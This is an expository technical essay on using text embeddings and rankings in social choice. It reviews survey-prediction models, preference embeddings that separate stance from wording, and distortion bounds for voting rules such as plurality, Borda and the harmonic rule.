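Matrix factorisation cannot place an item that nobody has rated, but a language model can, because it needs only the item's text. The model splits the text into word pieces, turns each piece into a vector, and passes the vectors through layers that adjust each one based on the others. The output is one vector per piece. To get a single vector for the whole text, developers average these or take the last one. Developers further train many embedding models on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, so that their vectors end up close to each other.

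*A Framework for Deductive Semantic Content Analysis at Scale in Science Education* (2025) recommends leaving punctuation, capital letters and small words in place, because embedding models work best on natural text. It also warns that vectors from different models are generally not comparable. A developer who switches models therefore has to embed every option again and can no longer use any voter vectors fitted to the old embeddings.

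Text embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of numbers. One way to shorten them is to use a *Matryoshka embedding*, which Kusupati and colleagues introduced in 2022. An ordinary embedding spreads information over all its numbers, so shortening it can make it much less useful. A Matryoshka model's training loss adds up the errors it makes using only the first 8 numbers, only the first 16, and so on up to the full vector. This pushes the most useful information to the front, so a developer can shorten the vector by keeping only the first part.

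*Principal component analysis* (PCA) reduces the number of entries in each vector after the model has produced it. It first subtracts the average vector from each option's vector, then finds the direction along which the options differ most. Each later direction is the one along which they differ most among those at right angles to all earlier ones. An option's new vector records its position along the first k directions, and no other k directions preserve more of the variation among the options. But the largest differences among the text vectors may have little to do with what voters disagree about.

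Subtracting the average can be useful in itself. Texts from one questionnaire share a style and a subject, which makes their embeddings similar. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) reports that negative correlations between survey items on human values appeared once the researchers subtracted an embedding of the questionnaire. In PCA, the subtraction also makes each coordinate average zero across the options, so any coordinate that isn't zero for every option is negative for at least one.

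### A missing step in the abortion survey

Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik use text embeddings for the second of their two data sets, a survey in which 100 people rated five statements about abortion. They embed the statements with a Matryoshka model and shorten the vectors with PCA. The shortened vectors necessarily contain negative numbers, but their theory requires non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Neither the AAAI paper nor the extended version with appendices states how they made the conversion, so a reader would have to look for it in the code they released.

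Option vectors can be converted into vectors with nonnegative entries that sum to 1 without changing any linear voter's ranking. The conversion first adds a constant to each coordinate so that no option has a negative entry. It then divides all the vectors by one common number, large enough that no option's entries sum to more than 1, and gives each option an extra coordinate that brings its sum to exactly 1. A voter's negative weights can then be removed by adding the same amount to all of that voter's weights. Because every option has the same sum, this raises every option's utility equally and leaves the ranking unchanged.

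The utilities depend on the constants the developer picks. Suppose PCA puts three statements at 1, 0 and −1 on a single axis. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 gives the vectors (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Adding 3 and dividing by 6 gives (⅔, ⅓), (½, ½) and (⅓, ⅔). A voter at (1, 0) ranks the statements the same way under both conversions. If this is the only voter and a rule picks the middle statement, the best possible welfare is 2 times the rule's welfare under the first conversion and 1.33 times under the second. If the rule picks the last statement, the ratio is infinite under the first conversion and 2 under the second.

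The paper describes its embeddings as representative examples that are "not essential to our method", which is fair for the algorithms, since they run on any suitable vectors. But a distortion of 1.3 on the abortion survey means little to a reader who doesn't know how the options and people were turned into vectors, because another equally faithful embedding could have produced a much larger or smaller number. Comparisons between rules on the same vectors are safer, although the size of the gaps between rules can also change with the embedding.

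A second problem is that vectors with too few dimensions cannot represent every ranking. Vectors of two non-negative numbers that sum to 1 all lie on a line, so they allow only two of the 120 possible rankings of five statements. Three numbers allow at most 20 rankings, four allow at most 72, and five can allow all 120. A respondent whose ratings follow an order that the vectors cannot represent has no matching voter vector, and the paper does not explain how it handles such respondents.

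### Where a voter's vector comes from

Matrix factorisation gives each voter a single vector, fitted to that person's past ratings. This works well for people who have rated a lot. If someone has given fewer ratings than the vector has numbers, many different vectors fit those ratings equally well, and the penalty on long vectors, or whatever else the developer added, determines which one the voter gets. Someone with no ratings gets no useful vector.

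A developer can also embed something the voter wrote, using the same model that embeds the options. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) does this with participants' free-text answers and compares their positions with the ratings the participants gave to statements. For each statement, the researchers leave out the participant's written justification for the rating, since it would reveal the rating. The method can place people who have never rated anything, but it relies on closeness between texts to indicate agreement.

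Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik's voting rules do without an estimate. They use the options' vectors and the voters' rankings, and treat every voter vector that fits a ranking as possible. For voter j this set is

F_j = {v : v ≥ 0, the entries of v sum to 1, and (c_a − c_b) · v ≥ 0 whenever j ranks a above b}

Very different voter vectors can produce the same rankings of the three films at (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Let a voter's vector be (x, 1 − x). Ana and Cal both rank the films 1, 2, 3, so we know only that their x is at least ½. Ben and Dee rank them 3, 2, 1 (if we accept the prediction for Dee), so their x is at most ½. The average x for the four could therefore be anything from ¼ to ¾, and either Film 1 or Film 3 could have three times the welfare of the other. The fitted vectors put the average at 0.49, which gives the films nearly equal welfare.

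A fitted vector gives a definite answer, but it can be wrong, and later calculations don't account for that. The set F_j contains the voter's true vector if the linear model holds and the ranking is honest. However, a rule that protects against every vector in F_j may give up welfare to guard against preferences that no voter holds. The set also depends on the options' vectors. If those are inaccurate, F_j can exclude the voter's true vector or be empty.

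The fitted vectors are still useful in the MovieLens experiment because they supply a known set of utilities, which lets Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik also check how a rule performs without assuming the worst case. The extended version reports the same kind of check for the abortion survey but does not specify whether the utilities used there are the respondents' own ratings or come from fitted vectors.

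### Predicting answers to the General Social Survey

*AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) is the main early work to combine both kinds of embedding in opinion research. The General Social Survey has asked representative samples of Americans about their opinions since 1972, but most of its questions appear in only one or two years. Kim and Lee wanted to fill these gaps. The revised version of their paper uses 68,846 people's answers to 3,699 questions from 33 rounds of the survey, with each answer reduced to one of two options, such as agree or disagree.

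Their model uses three vectors of 50 numbers each. The *question embedding* comes from a language model, Alpaca-7B, which reads the question and stays fixed while a small trainable layer shortens its output. The *respondent embedding* starts out random and changes during training until it fits that person's answers. The *period embedding* does the same for each survey year. The network joins the three into one list of 150 numbers, x₀, and passes it through three layers of the form

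x_{l+1} = x₀ ⊙ (W_l x_l + b_l) + x_l

where ⊙ multiplies the numbers in matching positions and W_l and b_l are learned. The repeated multiplication lets the effect of a question depend on who is answering and when. After some further layers, the output is the probability that the person agrees.

Kim and Lee's model is not a linear model of utility, so a developer could not use its respondent vectors in linear social choice. Its output also doesn't measure how strongly someone cares. Kim and Lee warn that a model trained on binary answers may separate supporters from opponents without capturing the difference between "agree" and "strongly agree", which welfare depends on.

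The accuracy measure is AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen "agree" answer a higher score than a randomly chosen "disagree" answer. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The model's AUC was 0.868 when individual answers were missing at random and 0.862 when a question was missing for a whole year. It dropped to 0.701 for questions that were absent from the training data. Smaller language models did worse on these unseen questions, with an AUC of 0.661 for GPT-J-6B and 0.573 for RoBERTa-large.

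The drop in accuracy looks worse for the public as a whole. Kim and Lee added up the individual predictions to estimate what share of Americans agreed with each statement. The estimate came within five percentage points of the survey result in 92 percent of cases for missing answers and 74 percent for missing years, but in only 17.5 percent for unseen questions. Votes on contested proposals are often decided by less than five points. Even these results may overstate the model's accuracy, because the unseen questions resembled others that remained in the training data, and they provide no evidence about topics the survey has never covered.

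In all three tasks, the model is also less accurate for Americans from racial minorities than for White respondents, for political independents than for strong partisans, and for people with less education and income than for those with more. The gaps are small. For missing years, the AUC is 0.028 higher for people with a graduate degree than for those who did not finish high school, and 0.013 higher for the top income group than for the bottom one.

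Matrix factorisation shows similar gaps without using any text, which suggests that the language model's training text is not the main cause. Kim and Lee conclude that the gaps more likely arise because some groups' opinions are more closely correlated, so one answer better predicts another. If so, a better language model will not close the gaps. The predictions also understate how much people within a group disagree. Both problems would affect the proposal by Conitzer and colleagues to predict the ratings of a representative sample and combine them. Each group would have its proper number of votes, but some groups' votes would contain more errors, and dissenters within a group would be underrepresented.

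### Does the text add anything to the answers?

Kim and Lee's comparison with plain collaborative filtering is less favourable to text embeddings than their headline results suggest. For answers missing at random, matrix factorisation scored 0.856, almost the same as their model's 0.868. It fell further behind on missing years, with 0.807 against 0.862. In a separate comparison they also added question text to the factorisation, once as word counts weighted by rarity (TF-IDF) and once as embeddings from SentenceBERT, a language model built for comparing sentences:

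| Method | AUC, missing answers | AUC, missing years |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Lee's model | 0.868 | 0.829 |
| Matrix factorisation, answers only | 0.856 | 0.728 |
| Matrix factorisation with word counts | 0.853 | 0.723 |
| Matrix factorisation with SentenceBERT | 0.854 | 0.723 |

Adding the text made factorisation slightly worse. Kim and Lee suggest that these versions lack the machinery language models use to process text. That could explain the result for word counts, but SentenceBERT is itself a language model. More likely, their model benefits from combining the question, the person and the year in a way that simple factorisation cannot. Their model clearly uses the text, since it predicts unseen questions better than chance. But the table is no reason to expect that adding a text embedding to a linear model will improve predictions about options people have already rated.

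*Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Its method, GEMS, treats people and answer choices as points in a network and predicts the missing links, using language representations only when necessary. GEMS matched or beat the strongest language-model baselines on the closed-ended tasks it was tested on. Those baselines were fine-tuned models of up to about 10 billion parameters, so much larger ones might do better. GEMS is more elaborate than matrix factorisation, but it also learns from the pattern of who chose what.

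*Aplaud* (2026) argues against using collaborative filtering for surveys because it ignores the wording of the questions and, when everyone answers the same ones, has no gaps or shared patterns to exploit. The first point is right for new questions, which have no answers to learn from. The second is hard to accept, because correlations between answers are clearer when everyone answers the same questions, and factorisation uses those correlations.

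Two other 2026 studies test language models against simple baselines. In *LLMs as survey respondents*, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) gave three models part of each person's survey answers and had them predict the rest. The answers came from a survey of 500 people about automated vehicles and another of 426 people about light electric vehicles such as e-scooters. The baseline turned each possible answer into a sentence, embedded it, and chose the one closest to an answer the person had already given.

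In the survey on automated vehicles, the language models beat this baseline whether they saw 20, 50 or 80 percent of the answers. In the survey on light electric vehicles, none of them clearly beat it with 20 percent, and only Gemini 3.7 Flash did with 80 percent. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl note that the models may have seen the automated vehicle data during training, since it is public and the other survey's data is not. They did not include a collaborative filtering baseline, which would have shown whether the models learned more from the known answers than a factorisation could.

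Asking a language model to play a respondent worked even less well in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026). On the General Social Survey, none of the four models tested predicted individual answers better than a lookup table based on demographics, which was right 59 percent of the time. On the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, the models scored 14 to 22 percentage points below the same kind of table when they had to give a single answer. The models worked from prompts, so these results are not direct evidence against embeddings, but they suggest that a model's general knowledge of people is a poor substitute for data from the people concerned.

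A developer has little reason to start from text for options that people have already rated. Matrix factorisation takes little compute, needs no language model, and comes close to the best results when the missing ratings are scattered. But a language model's new responses have no ratings, so their vectors have to come from text. Kim and Lee's predictions were weakest in the equivalent case, survey questions that nobody had been asked.

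## Whether text embeddings measure agreement

Developers usually train and test embedding models on tasks such as search, which reward *semantic similarity*, or closeness of topic and wording. A voting rule needs *preferential similarity*, which means that a person who endorses one text tends to endorse the other. Carter Blair, Ariel Procaccia and Milind Tambe find in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* that semantic similarity can substitute for preferential similarity only when people who agree also write alike.

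### Same words, opposite sides

In one paper's opening example, a person writes that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics if people want to be free. A second text is identical except that "legal" becomes "illegal" and "no place" becomes "a place". A third uses entirely different words to make the argument that freedom requires secular laws. The first writer would presumably endorse the third text and reject the second.

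The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, the inner product of two embeddings after scaling each to length 1. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The table shows each text's similarity to the first author's statement, computed with the embedding model sentence-T5-XL. The last two columns give the scores after two repairs that Blair and colleagues propose.

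| Text | Original embedding | After tuning | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, opposite stance | 0.87 | 0.79 | −0.74 |
| Same stance, different words | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

Blair and colleagues use the term *hard triplet* for a set of three texts. The *anchor* is the author's own statement, the *preference match* takes the same stance, and the *semantic distractor* uses the same words but takes the opposing stance. The original embedding places the distractor closer to the anchor than the preference match is. Tuning corrects the order by a margin of only 0.02, while projection separates the two texts widely.

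### Splitting the cosine margin

Write ψ(x) for the embedding of text x, scaled to length 1. Blair and colleagues assume that everything relevant to preferences on a topic lies in a small set of directions, the preference subspace S. Each embedding then splits into ψ_S(x), the part inside S, and ψ_⊥(x), the part at right angles to it, which carries style and wording. A voter who wrote anchor a has an ideal point at ψ_S(a) and values option x by

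U(a, x) = −‖ψ_S(a) − ψ_S(x)‖²

so utility falls with the square of the distance. *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* describes this kind of model, in which people prefer the alternatives nearest to them, as a canonical spatial model of preference. Expanding the squares gives the voter's preference for option p over option n:

U(a, p) − U(a, n) = 2Δ_S + Δ_norm

Δ_S = ψ_S(a) · (ψ_S(p) − ψ_S(n))

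Δ_norm = ‖ψ_S(n)‖² − ‖ψ_S(p)‖²

Cosine similarity uses the whole embedding. Because the two parts are at right angles, their inner products simply add up, and the difference between the two similarities is

cos(a, p) − cos(a, n) = Δ_S + Δ_T

Δ_T = ψ_⊥(a) · (ψ_⊥(p) − ψ_⊥(n))

Cosine therefore includes Δ_S, omits Δ_norm and adds Δ_T, a nuisance term that has no counterpart in the voter's utility.

In a made-up example, each embedding has three numbers, the first for stance and the other two for different writing styles. The anchor is (0.28, 0.96, 0), the preference match is (0.28, 0, 0.96) and the semantic distractor is (−0.28, 0.96, 0). Δ_S is 0.16 in favour of the match, but Δ_T is −0.92, so the distractor's cosine similarity to the anchor is 0.76 higher than the match's.

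Suppose the supporter writes in the anchor's style and the opponent writes in the other style. Δ_S is still 0.16, but Δ_T is now +0.92, and cosine gets the order right. It would do so even if the embedding contained no information about stance. People who share a view often share a vocabulary, and in those cases we cannot tell from a correct prediction which of the two terms produced it.

### Natural votes and hard triplets

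Blair and colleagues test embeddings on 11 data sets with 1,462 participants and 3,958 statements. Three are surveys, two on abortion and one on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, in which people wrote their opinions and then rated statements generated by a language model. Three come from Remesh and five from Polis, online platforms where participants write statements and vote on one another's. The topics include campus protests, Brexit and a minimum wage in Seattle.

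Closeness in an ordinary text embedding predicts approval. On the two platforms, the researchers sorted the statements each person had voted on by their similarity to that person's own text. People approved of the most similar fifth 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the least similar fifth, and the gap was roughly the same for all four embedding models tested.

A more direct test uses about 1.46 million triplets, each containing an anchor written by a participant, a statement that participant rated higher and one they rated lower. An embedding is correct when it places the higher-rated statement closer to the anchor, so guessing gives 50 percent. GPT-4o also rewrote real participants' anchors to produce 875 hard triplets. The first column of results is an average that weights the 11 data sets equally.

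| Embedding model | Natural triplets, % correct | Hard triplets, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 | 48.3 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 | 26.7 |
| BGE-large | 59.2 | 6.3 |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8 | 8.2 |

A score of 6.3 percent is much worse than guessing. BGE-large puts the opposing statement closer 15 times out of 16, so its errors will not average out across voters as random errors would.

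The hard triplets show that cosine is unreliable when wording and stance conflict. They do not establish Blair and colleagues' stronger conclusion that the preference signal on natural data comes almost entirely from the nuisance term. A hard triplet makes Δ_T as unfavourable as possible, and a strongly negative Δ_T can outweigh a useful Δ_S. Two natural statements may match the anchor's wording about equally well, and then even a small Δ_S decides the order.

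Newer models do not solve the problem. Of the 25 untuned models in the comparison, sentence-T5-XL scores highest on natural triplets. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scores 62.9 percent, and Voyage-4-large, released in 2026, scores 60.5 percent. Two models designed to separate opposing views or find contradictions score only 58.5 and 57.2 percent.

One of the abortion surveys, with 100 people and five statements, appears to be the one that Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik use. The 25 models score between 43.5 and 81.1 percent on this survey, so the choice of embedding model matters a great deal. These percentages do not measure errors in Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik's results, because their rules use only rankings for information about voters, not what respondents wrote. The options' vectors still affect the results, however, and an embedding that puts opposite statements at almost the same point makes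 choosing the wrong one look nearly harmless.

### Training on conflicts between stance and wording

The first repair, *decorrelated preference tuning*, trains the embedding model on artificial hard triplets. Blair and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write five opinions, from strong support to strong opposition, on each of 2,000 political and social issues. They then had GPT-4o rewrite a sample of these opinions as matches and distractors. Finally, they adjusted a small number of the model's parameters to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss, replacing the difference in reward with the difference between the two cosine similarities.

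Their Theorem 1 explains why this should help. Consider scores whose margin is Δ_B + λΔ_T, where Δ_B depends only on the preference subspace and λ is the weight on the nuisance term. Cosine has λ = 1. Let R(λ) be the average loss over the training triplets:

R(λ) = average of log(1 + exp(−(Δ_B + λΔ_T)))

Suppose the average Δ_T is zero or negative in every group of triplets with the same preference parts, and negative in some of these groups. Then R(λ) < R(1) whenever 0 ≤ λ < 1, so the loss is always lower when wording gets less weight than cosine gives it.

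The proof starts with the slope of R at λ = 0. A small increase in λ changes each margin in proportion to Δ_T. This lowers the margins on average, which raises the loss, so R has a positive slope at 0. Because the loss is convex, the slope never decreases as λ increases, so R keeps rising until λ = 1.

By the same argument, if R is already rising at 0, a negative λ would reduce the loss further, and a model trained for long enough would come to treat shared wording as a sign of disagreement. Blair and colleagues avoid this by stopping after 46 training steps on 750 triplets. The theorem does not give a stopping point. It also does not guarantee better predictions of real votes, because those predictions depend on how wording and stance are related in natural data.

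Tuning raises sentence-T5-XL's accuracy from 48.3 to 80.0 percent on hard triplets and from 65.2 to 68.6 percent on natural ones. BGE-large also improves, but only to 61.1 percent on natural triplets and 32.8 percent on hard ones, where it still usually picks the distractor.

GPT-4o wrote the test triplets from the same instructions as the training triplets, which might have made the test easier. When the researchers trained on rewrites by Claude Sonnet 4.6 or on rewrites made with differently worded instructions, the hard score stayed between 79 and 81 percent, so the gain does not depend on one model's phrasing. However, the right answers still come from the instructions given to GPT-4o, not from participants' votes.

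A control experiment shows that the conflict between stance and wording accounts for only part of the gain. Training with the same settings on easy triplets, in which the match shares the anchor's words and the opposing text does not, still raised the hard score to 71.1 percent, although the natural score fell to 64.3 percent, slightly below that of the untuned model. Showing the model many opposing opinions can therefore produce much of the gain on hard triplets. In a separate run on similar easy triplets, with training settings chosen to suit them, the natural score rose to 67.0 percent and the hard score to 59.3 percent. Easy triplets can therefore also improve predictions of real votes, but by less than hard ones do.

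The improvement on real votes is modest and uneven. Accuracy falls on three of the 11 data sets, including the chatbot survey, where it drops from 69.7 to 65.9 percent. That survey is the closest to the question of how an AI system should behave. Four of the Polis conversations have only four to six test participants each, but together they account for more than half of the rise in the average. When each of the 442 test participants counts equally, accuracy rises by an average of 2.0 percentage points. Predictions improve for 52 percent of participants and get worse for 31 percent.

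### Fitting a projection to votes

Deliberation platforms usually have some votes on the topic, although most participants vote on only a small share of the statements. According to Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*, platforms commonly infer the missing votes from patterns in the observed ones. The second repair uses the observed votes to find the preference subspace directly. Blair and colleagues leave the embedding model unchanged and learn a matrix L for each topic that reduces each text's embedding to 20 numbers. They choose L so that the squared distances between projected texts best predict the votes under the Bradley-Terry model.

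The projection gets 77.6 percent of natural triplets right, compared with 68.6 percent for the tuned model. It gets 81.1 percent of hard triplets right without training on them. It matches the tuned model with about 50 labelled triplets on a topic, and the benefit of extra data levels off at about 1,000.

For linear social choice, this encouraging result outweighs the failure of cosine similarity. A linear map can extract stance from an ordinary embedding, so the embedding contains that information, but cosine similarity gives it too little weight. A voter's vector can in principle extract it too. The danger is that shortening the embedding with principal component analysis may discard the directions that carry stance.

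The 77.6 percent figure for natural triplets, however, is weak evidence about new options. Blair and colleagues fitted the projection L on some participants and tested it on others, but in the surveys both groups rated the same statements, so L could have learned which statements are generally popular. They do not include a baseline that ranks statements by overall approval and ignores the anchors, which would show how much of the 77.6 percent comes from popularity. The hard triplets are better evidence because L had not been fitted to votes on any of those rewritten texts.

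Combining the two repairs by fitting the projection on top of the tuned model raises the hard score to 87.4 percent but leaves the natural score almost unchanged at 78.0 percent. A developer who tested only on held-out votes would therefore have seen almost no reason to combine them. Blair and colleagues suspect that a projection fitted to natural votes picks up some stylistic directions because they help predict those votes. If so, tuning first would remove some of these directions before the projection is fitted.

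### Inner products and distances

Linear social choice uses an inner product for utility, whereas the projection uses a distance. Blair and colleagues compared the two, along with versions that drop other assumptions:

| How the score is computed | Natural triplets, % correct | Hard triplets, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Distance after projection | 77.6 | 81.1 |
| Inner product after projection | 77.9 | 73.3 |
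| Distance, with separate projections for voters and options | 77.0 | 73.7 |
| Distance, with a neural network instead of a projection | 73.5 | 66.5 |

The inner product does as well as the distance on real votes, which is some support for the linear model, but nearly eight percentage points worse on hard triplets. The more flexible neural network does worse on both, so the linear map is not limiting the predictions.

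Blair and colleagues suggest that the inner product may be weak because the length of a statement's projected vector measures the statement's quality, which an inner product ignores. Their breakdown of the scores makes this doubtful, because on hard triplets the length term works against the preference match on average in nine of the 11 data sets. Including the term may instead help by leading to a better L during fitting.

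Distance utilities can still be used in linear social choice, at the cost of one extra dimension. For a voter with ideal point a,

−‖a − x‖² = 2a · x − ‖x‖² − ‖a‖²

The last term is the same for every option, so it does not affect the voter's ranking. The rest is the inner product of the voter vector (2a, −1) and the option vector (x, ‖x‖²). If three options lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, no linear voter can rank the middle one first. With the extra coordinate, the options become (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), and a voter with ideal point 1 has the vector (2, −1). This voter's utilities are 0, 1 and 0, so the voter ranks the middle option first.

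Dropping ‖a‖² shifts the zero point of each voter's utilities, which changes the ratios that distortion measures. The extra coordinate also allows voters who put a positive weight on it and prefer options far from some point, which may be unrealistic. A developer could rule them out by restricting the sign of that weight, but would need to carry the restriction over when converting to non-negative vectors.

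### How much a person's own words reveal

All these tests infer a voter's position from text that the voter wrote. Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 913 of the tuned model's remaining errors. It attributed 61 percent to misleadingly similar wording and 20.5 percent to anchors that revealed too little about the person's views. In a Polis conversation from Bowling Green, where comments are short, uninformative anchors accounted for 73 percent of the errors. No embedding model can recover an opinion that the text does not express, so the remedy for these errors is to ask people to say more about their views.

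People may not agree with the statements they submit, though Polis counts them as agreeing. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, checks this by predicting each author's view from their earlier votes and the correlations among other voters' answers. It predicts that the author would disagree with their own statement for 18.5 percent of the 6,980 statements with enough data. Some of these predictions will be wrong, since they too rely on correlations, but the figure is high enough that basing a voter's vector on a single submitted statement is risky.

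An earlier approach learned from votes instead of assuming that similar texts imply similar views. *A semantic embedding space based on large language models* (2024) describes a sentence encoder fine-tuned on the votes of 40,280 people across 59,986 debates to produce a "belief space", in which distance reflects which beliefs people tend to hold together. Training on votes uses people's actual preferences, but the control experiments by Blair and colleagues suggest that it may still reward the encoder for relying on wording where wording and stance coincide.

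*Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) already uses plain cosine similarity to measure utility. The paper studies how to choose questions for expert panels at citizens' deliberations, and it sets each participant's utility for a question equal to that question's cosine similarity to the one the participant proposed. It then checks *justified representation*, which requires that when k questions are chosen, no group of at least 1/k of the participants would all prefer the same other proposed question to every chosen one. The questions that human moderators chose failed this test in six of 12 sessions.

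De and colleagues validated the utilities in two ways. Cosine similarity distinguished duplicate from non-duplicate questions on the website Quora with an AUC of about 0.87, and lists optimised with one embedding model also scored well with others. Neither check involves preferences. Duplicate questions have the same meaning, which is what semantic similarity is supposed to detect, and different embedding models can agree because they share a bias. De and colleagues say they could not validate the utilities with the people who took part in these past deliberations.

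The assumption that people who write similar texts share interests is more plausible for questions than for opinions. The same answer would satisfy a supporter and an opponent of ranked-choice voting who both ask what it costs. If they instead state what the law should be, the same method could group them together as if they shared interests. *Social Choice with Text* (Grandi, Bredereck and colleagues, 2026) sets out a broader research agenda for using text processing in collective decisions, where many of the texts will be opinions.

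Welfare calculations also need to know how strongly people care, which the triplet test does not measure. Blair and colleagues checked this in the three surveys by comparing similarity with participants' ratings on a scale from 0 to 6. The table gives the rank correlation, which would be 1 if greater similarity always went with a higher rating:

| Survey | Original embedding | After tuning | After projection |
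|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, first survey | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Abortion, second survey | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Chatbot personalisation | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Both repairs help in every survey, but the correlations for chatbots remain low. Even a perfect rank correlation would show only that the order was right, not that a gap of 0.2 in similarity means the same amount of utility everywhere on the scale or for every person. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether the distances are calibrated.

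They recommend preference embeddings for making sense of a debate and bringing out a range of views, but not as a basis for binding decisions, citing Revel and Pénigaud in support. Using an embedding-based vote to decide how a language model behaves would be much closer to a binding decision than to making sense of a debate.

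## What rankings lose, and how the standard voting rules fare

Better embeddings describe the options more accurately, but most voting rules still use only voters' rankings, which leave out how strongly people feel. A rule based only on rankings will therefore sometimes fail to choose the option with the highest welfare, and theorists have worked out how far short each standard rule can fall.

### Distortion as a ratio of welfares

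In *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006) introduced *distortion* as a measure of this loss. They had software agents in mind, which usually assign each candidate an exact utility even though the election uses only their rankings. Caragiannis and Procaccia pointed out that reporting full utilities may take more communication than a system allows. In *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues applied the idea to people, who generally find it easier to rank options than to put numbers on them.

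Write W(c) for the welfare of option c. The distortion of a voting rule f is

distortion(f) = the largest possible value of W(best option) / W(option picked by f)

where the maximum covers every profile and all utilities that fit it. If f picks at random, the denominator is its expected welfare. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always finds a best option, and a distortion of 10 means that its winner can have as little as a tenth of the achievable welfare.

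*Instance distortion* is the same ratio for one given profile, at the worst utilities that fit its rankings. *Empirical distortion* is the ratio at one known set of utilities. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) shows the difference with an example in which half the voters prefer a to b, the other half prefer b to a, and the rule picks a. Each voter's two utilities sum to 1. In the worst case, the supporters of a are almost indifferent, valuing each option at about ½, while the supporters of b value b at 1 and a at 0. Then the average utility per voter is about ¼ for a and ¾ for b, so the instance distortion is 3. If all voters actually value their preferred option at 1 and the other at 0, the two options have equal welfare and the empirical distortion is 1.

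A coin toss between a and b would have an instance distortion of only 1.5, because its expected welfare is always half the total.

All of this depends on putting voters' utilities on a common scale. If utilities could be any size, one supporter of b might value it at a million, and no deterministic rule would have a finite distortion. The usual solution is to assume *unit-sum* utilities, which are non-negative and sum to 1 across the options for each voter. Whether this treats voters fairly is a separate ethical question.

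### When each voter's utilities sum to 1

Suppose there are n voters and m options. Under the unit-sum assumption, plurality has a distortion of at most m². At least n/m voters rank the winner first, and each of them values it at 1/m or more, so the winner's welfare is at least n/m². No option can have welfare above n.

No deterministic rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor. An example with ten options and 80 voters illustrates this limit. Eight of the options are each the first choice of ten voters. The supporters of four of these options all rank x, one of the two remaining options, second, and the supporters of the other four rank y, the other remaining option, second.

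If the rule picks x, everyone who ranks x second might care only about their favourite, and everyone else might value x at 0. The welfare of x is then 0, while y could have 20. The same problem arises if the rule picks y. Suppose the rule instead picks one of the eight favourites, say one whose ten supporters rank x second. Those ten voters might value all ten options equally, at 0.1 each, while nobody else values the winner at all, so the winner's welfare is 1. The 40 voters who rank y second might value it at ½, which brings y's total to 21. Every deterministic rule therefore has a distortion of at least 21 with ten options, and with m options the same construction gives m(m − 2)/4 + 1. Theorists drop the constants and say that the best deterministic distortion is *of order* m².

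Borda and Copeland have no finite bound. Three voters are enough to show this:

- Voter 1: A, B, C, D
- Voter 2: C, B, D, A
- Voter 3: D, B, A, C

B wins under Borda with 6 points against 4 for each of the others. It also wins under Copeland, because it beats each rival by two votes to one. But each voter might value their first choice at 1 and everything else at 0, and then B would give them no welfare.

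This matters for reward models because idealised Bradley-Terry training ranks responses in the same order as Borda, and training on majority labels ranks them in the same order as Copeland. Neither method guarantees any fraction of the best achievable welfare in this model. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) shows, however, that noisy votes change which rules do well.

The result for Borda also depends heavily on taking the worst case. Boutilier and colleagues prove that if voters' utilities are drawn independently and uniformly from an interval, Borda has the highest expected welfare of any rule. That assumption is unrealistic too, because real voters form camps and some options are better than others. But a rule that can fail completely on a contrived profile may still work well on most others.

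### What randomising gains

Picking an option uniformly at random reduces the distortion from order m² to at most m, because every voter's expected utility is then 1/m. The *harmonic rule*, which Boutilier and colleagues introduced, does better by also using the rankings. Half the time it picks uniformly at random. Otherwise it picks each option with probability proportional to its score, where an option gets 1 point from each voter who ranks it first, ½ from each who ranks it second, ⅓ from each who ranks it third, and so on.

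These scores work because a voter's k-th choice can be worth at most 1/k to them. The k − 1 options above it are worth at least as much, and the total is 1. An option's score is therefore never less than its welfare. The scores of all the options add up to n·H_m, where H_m = 1 + ½ + … + 1/m. If the best option has welfare W, the rule picks it in its second half with probability at least W/(n·H_m). Taking both halves together,

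expected welfare ≥ ½ · n/m + ½ · W²/(n·H_m) ≥ W/√(m·H_m)

The last step uses the fact that the average of two positive numbers is at least the square root of their product. The distortion is therefore at most √(m·H_m), which is about 23 for 100 options, compared with plurality's bound of 10,000.

No randomised rule can guarantee distortion below order √m. Suppose 100 voters form ten groups of ten, and each group ranks a different one of 100 options first. Any rule must choose at least one of these ten favourites with probability 10 percent or less. The voters who rank that favourite first might value it at 1 and the other options at 0, while the other 90 voters value all 100 options equally, at 0.01 each. The favourite then has a welfare of 10.9 and every other option has 0.9. The rule's expected welfare is at most 1.9, so its distortion is at least 5.7.

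Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, closed the remaining gap with the first rule that achieves distortion of order √m. The rule uses small committees of options, chosen so that as many voters as possible rank at least one committee member highly. They explain that ignoring a large group's favourites is risky because that group may care a great deal while everyone else may be indifferent. They also note that the probabilities can represent shares of something divisible, such as a budget. For a language model, they could be the shares of conversations in which it gives each response.

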